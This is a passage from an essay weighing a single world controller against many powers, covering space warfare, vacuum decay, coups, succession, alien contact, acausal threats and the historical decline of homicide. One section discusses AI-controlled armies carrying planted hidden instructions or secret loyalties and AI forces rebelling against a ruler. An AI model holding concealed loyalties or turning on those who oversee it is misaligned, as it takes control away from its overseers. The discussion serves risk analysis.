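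Treaties might reduce that burden but would be difficult to verify. Millidge notes that a laser able to reach another galaxy differs little from the equipment a peaceful civilisation would use to send power between its stars. Inspectors could confirm that it existed without learning what its owners meant to do with it. One of Millidge's less resource-intensive defenses, hiding important equipment behind a black hole, may not work at all. Black holes bend light around themselves, and the critique points out that this can focus the beam on the area behind them.

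Unknown physics could overturn this analysis. One of Wiblin's readers compares our position to the early days of flight, when people expected aircraft to be stable "boats in the sky" and then had to learn to control unstable ones. Another points out that invaders who carried one end of a wormhole could bring reinforcements through it, although defenders could also use wormholes to move their forces. Because such discoveries could help either side, they are a reason to be less confident that defenders would have the advantage, but not a reason to expect that attackers would.

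Even perfect defenses would not prevent extortion. Alice could threaten to fill her own galaxy with mistreated animals, and Bob's defenses around his galaxy would not stop her.

### War at shorter range

Distance gives the defender much of its advantage. Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by one metre per second, in a direction the attacker cannot predict, right after the light the attacker will see leaves it. The table shows how far the habitat strays from its expected position by the time a laser beam arrives, ignoring gravity, and how many Earth-sized spots the attacker would have to hit to be sure of destroying it.

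| Distance | Age of the attacker's information | Distance strayed | Spots to hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 light-hour, within a solar system | 2 hours | 7 km | 1 |
| 10 light-years, between nearby stars | 20 years | 630,000 km | 10,000 |
| 50,000 light-years, across a galaxy | 100,000 years | 3 billion km | 250 billion |
| 2.5 million light-years, to Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 600 trillion |

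Dodging is much less effective between nearby stars, and within a solar system it hardly works against a beam this wide. Millidge accepts that attack and defense would be "much more finely balanced" between neighboring stars, or in a galaxy that several factions shared, and expects defenders to keep only a small advantage there. Millidge also accepts that short wars could happen early in a galaxy's history, when rival settlers arrive at about the same time.

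Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in Earth orbit. Some favour the attacker because a satellite is visible, exposed and far from help, whereas a defender on land can hide, dig in and fight close to its bases. An article in the online magazine Inkstick argues that the balance is shifting decisively towards defense, because operators now launch constellations of thousands of satellites and an attacker gains little by destroying a few. Millidge advises relying on numbers in the same way on a larger scale, since many cheap targets are safer than a few valuable ones.

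Early settlement would be more like orbit than like a war with Andromeda. Rivals would start on the same planet or around the same star, with most of their people and factories in known locations. A large structure near the Sun would be exposed while its owners were building it. The essay *Colder Wars* claims that mutual assured destruction would not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. This claim seems too strong for civilisations with billions of hidden habitats, which could survive a first strike and retaliate. It is more plausible for rivals that each live on one or two planets.

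Wiblin expects the settlement phase, a race to claim galaxies lasting a few million years, to decide almost entirely who owns what, because a galaxy's first owner would probably keep it. He takes this as good news, since later wars would waste little. But it also makes the early conflicts more important. If a brief lead near the Earth could secure billions of galaxies permanently, even the loss of the solar system in a war would be very small compared with the gain. A power that expected to lose the race would have good reason to attack while it could still reach its rivals. Secure ownership in the distant future could therefore make the present more dangerous, unless the powers agreed how to divide the galaxies before anyone was ready to launch.

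### Disasters that one actor could cause

Some physical processes, if they are possible, could destroy a civilisation of any size from a single starting point. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone lists ten kinds of galaxy-scale threat. The clearest example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a strong enough disturbance might tip a small region into a more stable one. That region would expand at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. Stone also lists strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, and self-replicating machines programmed to seek out and destroy life.

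Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible and strange matter 20%. If anything on the list is possible, the danger grows with the number of settlements. Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion inhabited star systems, and each system has one chance in 100 billion of starting such a disaster in any given century. The chance that at least one does is then 63% per century. Stone concludes that a disaster is effectively certain unless some form of government prevents it everywhere, and that nobody should travel to other stars until the problem is solved.

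Toby Ord, replying to Stone, offered a simple model of how settling more planets can first reduce risk and then increase it. Each century, each planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle a lost planet, so civilisation ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys everyone. With one planet, the risk is about 10% per century, and with two it is about 1%. The risk is lowest with about six planets, at roughly seven in a million. Beyond six, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63% per century.

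Lukas Finnveden was more optimistic. He pointed out that Stone's 50% came from a survey about whether vacuum decay was possible in principle, and that the survey's estimate of the chance that anyone could cause it deliberately was significantly lower, though the commenter who estimated the loss to locusts put the chance that it was feasible at around 40%. Finnveden also doubted that self-replicating machines could defeat an advanced civilisation, because it could probably find and destroy them in time. He expected very capable AIs to have plenty of time to work on these problems before settlers reached other stars. Stone agreed with most of this.

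A small risk also does not necessarily add up to certain disaster. Stone's calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every century. If it started at 1% per century and halved every century, the total risk over all time would be only about 2%. Ord thinks civilisation needs this kind of steady decline to survive indefinitely, but it is harder to achieve while the number of settlements is growing by billions. Sandberg also expects the expansion of the universe to end all contact between clusters of galaxies in about 100 billion years, after which a disaster in one could not spread to the others.

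Stone believes that attackers would eventually have the advantage in wars between star systems, and admits that this is a minority view. But vacuum decay would be a danger even if Millidge is right about every weapon. A dispersed civilisation is safe from lasers because the attacker has to find each habitat, and safe from projectiles because it can push them aside. An expanding bubble of vacuum decay would reach every habitat in its path without being aimed, and it would give no warning and could not be deflected. Defense dominance also discourages conquest by making it unprofitable, but this does not protect against an accident or someone who wants to destroy everything. An ordinary conqueror would have no reason to cause vacuum decay, because it would bring nobody any resources. However, a power that could trigger it would be able to extort every other power within reach, although it would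 be threatening itself as well.

These disasters are the strongest reason to think that a world of many powers might lose almost everything, because one failure would be enough. But they do not depend directly on how many different values people hold. Ord had long favoured a common constitution to stop settlements from attacking one another, but Stone's essay made him realise that accidents would multiply even among settlements that agreed about everything. A single controller with 100 billion settlements would face the same problem if each had a laboratory that could make a fatal mistake. Ord suggests ensuring that almost no settlement could cause such a disaster. Most could contain only machines that gather energy, or people living in virtual worlds who cannot affect anything outside them. A ruler could impose such limits, but so could a group of powers that agreed on them before sending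 anyone out.

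## Conflicts a single controller would still face

A ruler could forbid settlements to fight or to build dangerous laboratories, but a ban works only if someone enforces it. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and police, and any of them might turn on him. A ruler of all humanity might also meet aliens, or face threats from civilisations too far away to meet. The second premise, that a single controller would avoid most losses from conflict, depends on how much these conflicts would waste.

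### How autocrats fall

Insiders remove dictators far more often than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders from the government, the inner circle or the security forces removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and 20 were assassinated. Foreign powers removed the other 16, and foreign attack is the only one of these threats that a single controller would no longer face.

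Coups are still common. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 were conspiracies. Plotters who went ahead succeeded slightly more than half the time. The list includes coups against democracies, such as Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar in late 2025.

Svolik's explanation resembles Fearon's account of war. A dictator and his allies may agree to share power, but no higher authority can enforce the agreement, and either side can resort to violence. Suppose the allies receive 40% of the spoils, and a rebellion would succeed half the time and give them 60%. Rebelling is then worth 30% to them, so the dictator can safely cut their share to just above that. If he spends the savings on buying off some officers, the next rebellion might succeed only two times in five, and he can cut their share to about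 24%. No single cut is worth rebelling over, but after enough of them the allies can no longer threaten him. Allies who foresee this have a reason to rebel early, just as a declining state has a reason to start a preventive war.

Svolik calls a ruler who gets this far an *established autocrat*. Few rulers do, and their own allies seldom overthrow them after that. Stalin died of a stroke, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein. A single controller would presumably be an established autocrat too, so the 68% applies more to the years when someone is still gathering power than to the long reign that might follow.

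A single ruler can still lose the loyalty of the soldiers who fight for him. General Abdourahamane Tchiani took power in Niger in 2023, dissolved the political parties and promoted officers with personal ties to him. On 29 August 2026, mutineers held the main air base in the capital and fought loyal troops near the presidential palace. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard and held out until Russian forces intervened. Some of the mutineers came from the regions where jihadists had killed the most soldiers. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) says the junta's leaders had kept power to themselves while junior officers bore the losses of a war they had little say in. In 2025, soldiers at one garrison had mutinied over shortages and detained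 the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

A ruler of everything might have no foreign wars to fight, but would also have no foreign power to call on for help. Benin's government survived a coup attempt in late 2025 only after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force stepped in, according to ADF Magazine.

Most coups destroy very little compared with a war between great powers, so counting coups is a poor way to measure losses from conflict. Coups matter more because they can change whose values guide the government. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of spreading power, argues that putting ultimate power in one place makes people compete harder for it and favours the ruthless. Someone who accepts a single controller because they trust that person's values may therefore end up with a successor they would never have chosen. Even a small risk adds up over a long reign.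 If the chance of overthrow were one in a thousand each year, a ruler would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years.

### Succession

Even if nobody overthrows a ruler, the ruler's death can start a fight over succession. Thomas Hobbes, who defended undivided power, warned that without a rule of succession, people governed by one man would return to a condition of war as soon as he died. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, compare an autocracy to an arch with the ruler as its keystone. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) recounts how the empires of Alexander, Charlemagne and Genghis Khan all broke up in fights over who should inherit.

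Naming an heir does not necessarily prevent conflict over the succession, because an heir gains from the ruler's early death and can use the position to gather supporters. Political scientists call this the *crown-prince problem*. Elizabeth I of England hesitated to name a successor because her subjects would "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed". But if there is no heir, the ruler's followers cannot count on anyone to reward their loyalty later, so they start preparing for a struggle or even a coup.

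Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

| Who inherited | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Elected ruler | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

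An eldest son is an obvious heir and young enough to wait, while a brother is just as obvious but may die before the king. The rule of the eldest son spread as states were growing stronger, which could explain part of the difference, but Kokkonen and Sundell still found a substantially lower risk under this rule after controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Another of their studies, summarised in the blog post *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, covers 28 states over 800 years. It looks at kings who died naturally, since a brewing civil war would not cause such a death. Civil war became substantially more likely after these deaths, but the increase was smaller where the eldest son inherited.

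Most of today's autocrats avoid grooming a successor, and many dictatorships end with their first leader. The OUPblog essay argues that elections are the best solution to succession found so far, because they replace rulers regularly without bloodshed. But if voters can replace the ruler, they also hold power, and the ruler is no longer a single controller.

An AI, or a person who never aged, would not need an heir. That would prevent the struggle at the ruler's death, but an ambitious deputy would have no reason to be patient, as an eldest son does, because he could never inherit and could take power only by force. An AI that keeps improving itself also faces something like a succession with every new version, since it has to be sure that its replacement will have the same goals.

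### The cost of staying in power

Rulers use up resources by paying off the powerful and by watching and intimidating everyone else. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out that a ruler who cannot trust the elite has little reason to invest for the long term and does better to spend on favours for rivals. *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* argues that repressing insiders can raise the risk of a coup, while winning them over, for instance with seats in a legislature, can lower it.

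A ruler can often keep control without violence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a review of research on authoritarian rule, describes how modern autocrats manipulate information because it costs less than open repression, and use harassment and threats to stop opposition before it spreads. AI could make these methods even cheaper. If a ruler spent 1% of all resources on surveillance and policing, the conflict loss from this source would be only 1%, far below what the first premise predicts for a world of many powers. The ruler might lose much more by forbidding useful things because they could support a rebellion, such as strong, independent settlements.

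### Would AI soldiers and officials stay loyal?

Security forces can restrain a government by overthrowing it or by refusing its orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI could weaken both restraints, because a government with autonomous weapons and better surveillance would depend less on its soldiers and could shut down protests before they grew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build a completely loyal force of drones and robots. With such a force, if it had worked as intended, most of the 205 dictators overthrown by insiders might have kept power.

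The same essay warns that automated armies could also make coups more likely. Insiders could plant hidden instructions, or enemies could break into the computers that control the army. A cyberattack would be especially tempting because, if it succeeded, it would give the attacker the army's weapons as well as disable its defenses. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that someone could build secret loyalties into an AI system, which are hard to detect.

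Automation also changes the risk of disloyalty. If a ruler has a thousand human commanders, each with an independent 1% chance of being a traitor, about ten will be traitors, which is too few to take over. If one AI model commands every unit and has a 1% chance of a secret loyalty, the ruler has a 1% chance of losing the whole army at once. Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers. With three systems, any two of which could stop the third, the chance that at least two were disloyal would be about 0.03%. But the ruler would then depend on three suppliers, who could demand a share of power.

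*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that these states rely on loyalty and a sense of honour, which machines can only simulate, and that automation will leave many citizens redundant and resentful. The point about honour is weak, because a ruler needs obedience, whatever the feeling behind it. The difficulty is verifying that an AI will still obey when it has a chance to take over. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong summary of the Forethought report, pointed out that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. A human ruler might therefore replace generals who could rebel with machines that could rebel far more effectively.

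If the single controller is an AI, it may be better able to inspect its subordinates, since it could read their code and test copies of them. This would also reduce the secrecy that, according to Svolik, makes dictators and their allies suspicious of each other. Human regimes try to reduce this secrecy by holding regular committee meetings with formal rules.

### Copies and distant settlements

A settlement in Andromeda that asked Earth for instructions would wait five million years for the answer. The controller would therefore have to rely on agents who could act without orders. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. A copy of it could travel with every group of settlers.

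Copies of a ruler have nothing to fight over if they all want the same thing for the world. But if the original wanted to be in charge, each copy will want to be in charge itself, and they will be rivals from the start. This makes a ruler who gained power because they loved it a particularly bad person to copy.

The values of the controller's copies can also change. Machines can guard against random errors by comparing their values with backups, but this does not help when copies change their values by thinking. Two copies that spend a million years considering what makes a life go well, with different experiences and evidence, may reach different conclusions. The controller could forbid copies to reconsider their values, but any mistake in those values would then be permanent. If it lets them reconsider, the copies may eventually hold many different sets of values, even though they all started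 with the same one.

In *MAD with aliens?*, a study of deterrence between civilisations, Korhonen (2013) expects that if travel between stars remains difficult, colonies will be very independent and will decide for themselves whether to fight their neighbours. A controller of 20 billion galaxies would face 200 million rebel galaxies if only 1% broke away. The fighting might not destroy much, since a galaxy is probably much easier to hold than to conquer. But that would also make it hard for loyal settlements to retake the lost galaxies, and the rebels could threaten to create things the controller hated. The controller could keep all settlements too weak to rebel, but they would then also be too weak to resist rebels or aliens.

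### When civilisations meet

The economist Robin Hanson, whose earlier model described a wasteful race for space, has since estimated when humanity might meet aliens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Advanced life probably has to pass through several very unlikely steps, and the chance that a planet completes *n* such steps in a given time grows as that time to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long, so most civilisations should arise long after ours.

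Hanson and colleagues explain this with *grabby* civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. They will eventually fill the universe, and nobody like us can appear in a region they have already taken. Civilisations like ours must therefore arise early or not at all. We see no grabby civilisations in the sky, which suggests that they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. If they were slow, we would probably see some of their regions from far away, but if they are fast, they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion.

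The model assumes that today is a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin. If so, such civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and we might meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill count as within humanity's reach. Aliens would then take most of the galaxies within our reach, whether or not humanity had a single ruler.

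These numbers are uncertain. Humanity would look less early if planets around small, long-lived stars were rarely habitable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without changing how whole galaxies look. An empty sky would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility and find that it would allow slower expansion.

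The model does not predict what would happen when two civilisations met. Hanson and colleagues say the two might fight or keep the peace, and that a grabby civilisation might trigger vacuum decay soon after it begins.

Korhonen asks whether one civilisation would attack another only because the other might become dangerous later. He compares this with the early Cold War, when a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed provoking a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. To avoid a counterattack, an attacker would have to find all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and be sure that no third civilisation would intervene. If the attacker is 95% sure of each, the chance of a counterattack is 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). At 90% each, it is 34%.

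Korhonen treats the four conditions as independent. If each is 95% likely to hold but one mistake, such as bad intelligence, would make all four fail together, the risk of failure is only 5%. But he estimates that being able to threaten 1 to 10% of what an attacker has may be enough to deter it, so even a 5% risk might deter an attacker if retaliation could destroy everything it has.

Survivors and decoys would make an attack more dangerous for the attacker. Korhonen writes that 5,000 survivors growing by 1% a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still very short for an attacker that wants permanent safety. A civilisation that looks primitive might also be bait set out by a stronger one to expose aggressors. Korhonen concludes that wars between civilisations would probably be rare. His argument works best for civilisations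 confined to a few planets. If each side held millions of galaxies, retaliation could destroy only a small part of the other's territory, and peace would depend more on how hard it is to conquer a galaxy.

### Would a united civilisation bargain better?

A united humanity could make and keep a single agreement with aliens, while separate powers might make incompatible ones. Unity would also stop one reckless faction from starting a war. Korhonen expects retaliation to be indiscriminate, so peaceful powers could suffer for an attack by another power of their species. He suggests that the greatest danger to an aggressive civilisation might come from members of its own species, who would want to stop it before it attacked.

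Many powers might also neglect their common defense. Suppose guarding the border against aliens costs 10 and saves each of ten powers 3. Together they would gain 20, but no power alone would pay the full 10 to save 3. One ruler would pay it, and the ten powers could pay 1 each if they had a way to enforce the arrangement.

The case for a single ruler is weaker when it comes to extortion. If Bob cares about animals and owns a tenth of humanity's galaxies, an alien that threatens to mistreat animals can take at most that tenth. If Bob rules everything, the alien can demand everything, whereas if the ruler is Alice, who does not care about animals, the same threat gains nothing. If we don't know who will rule, the average loss may be the same with one ruler as with many, but one ruler makes the outcome much more extreme. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also warns that concentrating capabilities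 in one place creates a tempting target for attack or extortion. Ten powers would deter attackers better than one, since an attacker who destroyed one would still have to worry about the other nine.

Neither side of this comparison is clearly better. The case for unity in dealing with aliens is mostly a case for a joint foreign policy, which allied states can have without letting one person decide what each does at home.

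### Threats without contact

Some galaxies are so far away that no signal will ever pass between them and us. Some people think a civilisation there could still make threats that matter here, through *acausal* reasoning. Agents who cannot affect each other can still make connected choices, because they think the same way or because one has predicted what the other will do. To reason acausally is to take this connection into account when choosing.

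Imagine two identical copies of an AI in sealed rooms. Each can either keep 1 unit of resources or give the other 3. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, so each seems to do better by keeping its unit. If both reason this way, both end up with 1. But because the copies are identical, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 1 each or 3 each. A copy that reasons acausally takes this into account and gives. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational.

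An acausal threat relies on a model of the other party instead of an identical copy. Suppose Alice lives beyond any possible contact with Bob but can work out how someone like him would think. She decides to fill one of her galaxies with mistreated animals unless her model of Bob builds statues she likes. Bob works out that someone like Alice may exist and may have made this decision. He cannot see the animals or send her a message, but if he cares about animals everywhere, he may build the statues. Alice gains only if she values statues she will never see.

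There are good reasons to expect such threats to fail. Refusal works for the same reason it does against ordinary threats, provided Alice can tell from her model of Bob that he would refuse. An agent that considers only the effects of its own actions is also safe, because nothing it builds can affect Alice, but it would miss the benefits that the two copies get from giving. Even if Bob were willing to respond, he would have to guess which threateners exist. For every Alice who wants statues, there might be another who would punish him for building them. He can also decline to model distant extorters in detail, which leaves them no way to influence him.

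Despite these arguments, someone might still carry out an acausal threat. Alice may model Bob badly, a mistake he could never correct, or she may have committed herself to threatening people like him whatever they do. Nobody has evidence about how common such civilisations are or how accurately they could predict one another, so any estimate of the loss would be a guess.

A single controller would rely entirely on one *decision theory*, a rule for choosing actions given what one believes and wants. Suppose any given theory has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets extorters take everything from those who follow it. A single controller then has a 10% chance of losing everything. Ten equal powers that choose their theories independently would also lose a tenth of their combined holdings on average, but the chance that they all lose everything is only one in ten billion.

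The two cases are equally good on linear values, but hedging has an advantage on views that put a ceiling on value. If half of all galaxies were enough to reach the ceiling, the ten powers would fall short in about one case in 7,000, compared with one in ten for the single controller. The advantage shrinks if the powers copy their theories from one another, or if one power's willingness to give in encourages extorters to threaten the rest.

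The table compares a single controller with a multipolar world for each source of conflict.

| Source of conflict | Effect of centralization | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War, arming and racing among human powers | Removes | The controller has no equals to fight, as long as it keeps control |
| Threats among people with different values | Reduces | Subordinates have fewer resources, but can still sabotage or take hostages |
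| Overthrow by insiders | Adds | The prize is larger and no outsider can help, though reliable AI forces would lower the risk |
| Disputed succession | Adds where it replaces democracies | One dispute can divide the whole civilisation, unless the ruler never needs replacing |
| Repression | Adds where it replaces democracies | The ruler must keep everyone else from gaining power |
| Drift of distant settlements | Reduces | Copies can start with the same values, but may not keep them |
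| War with aliens | Reduces slightly | No human faction can provoke a war alone, but the aliens remain |
| Extortion by aliens | Leaves | The average loss may be the same, but everything depends on one target |
| Acausal threats | Leaves | The average loss may be the same, but a total loss is more likely |

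## Central authority and violence within societies

Rulers have been taking over the job of protecting people for more than five thousand years. How this has affected violence is the closest available test of whether a single controller would keep the peace.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without "a common Power to keep them all in awe" are in a condition of war, everyone against everyone else. By war he meant any period in which people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance of peace, even if no one is fighting at the time. They have reason to strike first, and little reason to farm or build when someone else may take the results. Hobbes's solution was for everyone to hand their power to a sovereign, who could be one man or an assembly. In Fearon's terms, the sovereign is an outside enforcer who makes promises believable.

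If Hobbes was right, killing should fall where a central authority takes hold and rise where one collapses. But authority usually arrives with wealth, trade, courts and new customs, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced the killing. A fair count also has to include the people the authority itself kills. Hobbes offered no figures. He doubted that the whole world had ever lived without a central authority, and gave as his example of such a life the native peoples of America, who he thought had no government beyond small families.

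Hobbes also didn't think his argument applied equally to states. He wrote in the same chapter that kings watch one another with weapons drawn, like gladiators, but that their rivalry does not cause the misery lawless individuals suffer, because kings protect their subjects' work. A weaker neighbour can kill a person in his sleep, whereas a state can keep guards awake. The powers of a multipolar future would be more like Hobbes's kings than his individuals.

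### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

In 1278, royal judges in London recorded 145 killings from the 25 years since the court had last met. The city had perhaps 40,000 people, so there were about 15 killings a year per 100,000 residents. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) combines about 390 such estimates from more than 90 publications with modern national statistics. Its average for Europe falls from 41 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The decline began at different times in different regions.

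| Killings per 100,000 people a year | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13th and 14th centuries | 23 | 47 | no data | 56 (few estimates) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Better medicine probably saved few wounded people before the late nineteenth century, so it explains little of the early decline in homicide. Early courts missed many killings, perhaps nine in ten in Amsterdam, so homicide may have fallen more steeply than the records show.

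The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Norbert Elias, who developed it in the 1930s, long before anyone had these figures. As kings gained a monopoly on force, nobles who had lived by fighting had to win favour at court, where a hot temper was a handicap. Trade made people depend on more strangers, which also rewarded those who could restrain themselves and plan ahead. Over generations this restraint became a habit, and courtly manners spread to the rest of society. The theory fits Eisner's findings that elite violence fell more than violence by other people, and that public fights between men, often over insults, fell more than killings within families.

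Some historians reject the medieval figures. Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021), in *Hard numbers?*, point out that the Swedish town of Vadstena had only about 400 residents when its rate reached 120, so roughly one killing every two years was enough to produce that rate. A much-quoted rate of 110 for fourteenth-century Oxford uses four years of records, because the historian who calculated it left out two years with fewer killings, assuming the records for those years were incomplete. In Hertfordshire, a better population estimate cuts the rate for the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6. Schwerhoff and colleagues accept that violence declined in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, at least in the towns and counties with the best records. The decline therefore seems real, but it may have been much smaller than Eisner's averages suggest.

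Even on Eisner's figures, stronger government alone is a poor explanation for the decline in killing. The decline came early in England, which had a small army and little bureaucracy, and in the Low Countries, a loose association of largely independent units. Some Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 residents, but everyday violence continued. Eisner concludes that the decline corresponds "more with integration based on trust than with control based on coercion". In northern Europe people gradually came to accept the state as legitimate, while in the south many remained hostile to it.

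Courts and customs changed too. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher stabbed to death another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and the killer paid the victim's family a fine and remained a respectable man. By the seventeenth century, judges across the continent treated such killers as criminals, and insults had begun to matter less. Eisner's earlier study, *Modernization, Self-Control and Lethal Violence* (2001), also partly credits schools and religious reform for the decline in violence.

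Homicide rates could vary widely between cities under the same king. *Spatial Dynamics of Homicide in Medieval English Cities*, by Eisner, Brown and colleagues, maps 355 killings in fourteenth-century London, York and Oxford using coroners' inquest records. The University of Cambridge's *Medieval Murder Maps* puts Oxford's rate at four to five times that of the other two cities. It also reports that, among those in Oxford whose background is known, about three quarters of both victims and killers were probably students or members of the university. The doubts about Oxford's figures also apply here, but if the gap was close to that large, the strength of the crown cannot explain it.

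### Societies without states

A second body of evidence compares people who live under states with people who don't. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley used nine archaeological cases to estimate that war caused between 7% and 40% of deaths in prehistoric societies. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the comparison famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he estimated that violence caused around 15% of deaths in prehistoric small-scale societies.

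The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, in *Pinker's List* (2013), objects that these figures rely on sites with unusually many violent deaths. Rates for more recent peoples can have the same problem. Our World in Data's *Data review* gives 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year for the Kato of California in the 1840s, and traces the figure to an essay called *A Kato War*. A rate calculated from a small group's wartime losses is weak evidence of its rate in a normal decade.

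In *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied 148 deadly episodes in a systematically chosen sample of 21 nomadic hunter-gatherer societies. Lone individuals committed more than half of the killings, and most of the episodes arose from accidents or personal disputes rather than war. Bowles replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) that they had misattributed claims about the prevalence of war to him, since he had been answering a different question. The distinction between war and personal violence matters for the origins of war, but less for Hobbes, whose sovereign was supposed to prevent murders as well as battles.

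In *Violence Before Agriculture*, the most careful comparison so far, Thomson and Halstead separate hunter-gatherers from farmers and conclude that Pinker's 15% is much too high for people who lived before farming. Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, disagrees with parts of their report but accepts it as the likely standard reference and uses its figures to defend his main claim.

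| Group | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
| --- | --- |
| People before farming, from skeletons | 103 |
| Hunter-gatherers observed in recent times | 124 |
| Early farmers without states, from skeletons | 277 |
| Small-scale farmers observed in recent times | 595 |
| The world in the twentieth century | 75 |
| The world from 2000 to 2019 | 8 |

Thomson and Halstead call the underlying data very unreliable. Converting injured skeletons into death rates took a lot of guesswork, and almost all the skeletons from before farming date from the last 12,000 years. They also point out that modern medicine saves many victims who would once have died, so it isn't clear that hunter-gatherers attacked one another more often than people did in the twentieth century. Two decades is also a short period for judging the present rate, because one war between great powers could raise it enormously.

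The largest gap in violence among groups without states is between hunter-gatherers and farmers. Neither had a state, so something else must explain it. Nomads can walk away from a quarrel and have no stores of food to steal, while farmers must stay and defend their fields. This supports part of Hobbes's argument, because people needed protection most when they had something to lose and could not leave. Powers that owned galaxies would resemble the farmers in this respect, although their property would probably be much harder to raid.

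### Injuries in the ancient Middle East

Skeletons can also show how violent life was as the first states formed. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, compiled evidence on 3,539 skeletons from seven modern countries, including Turkey, Iraq and Iran. They counted weapon wounds and skull injuries above the line of a hat brim, because accidents usually damage the skull lower. About 9% of the skeletons had at least one such injury.

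Injuries were most common between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and proto-states appeared, and then became rarer until about 1550 BCE. Baten and colleagues put the drop from the peak to the Middle Bronze Age at about 6%, but their coefficient is on a logarithmic scale and implies a fall of more than 80%. The estimate is rough because only 199 skeletons date from that period. Injuries increased again in the following centuries, as drought and invasion broke up many states and new empires expanded. Assyria, for example, conquered its neighbours and deported people on a massive scale.

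The decline fits Hobbes's theory, but also the alternatives. Written law codes spread most between 2400 and 1700 BCE, when long-distance trade also peaked. Baten and colleagues tested whether drought, population, iron weapons or horses could account for the changes, and found that none did. Inequality doesn't explain the decline either, because it was growing at the time. Baten and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. Central authority was present when violence peaked, when it fell and when it rose again, so having a ruler was evidently not enough to keep violence low. The Bronze Age states that coincided with less violence had also learned to settle disputes, and they directed much of their remaining aggression abroad.

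### Guns and courts in Papua New Guinea

The Enga, who farm in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, provide a test within living memory. Their clans had long fought one another until Australian patrols suppressed most of the fighting in the mid-twentieth century. The wars returned around independence in 1975. Polly Wiessner and Nitze Pupu report in *Toward Peace* (2012) that young men began to replace bows and arrows with guns around 1990 and that deaths soared.

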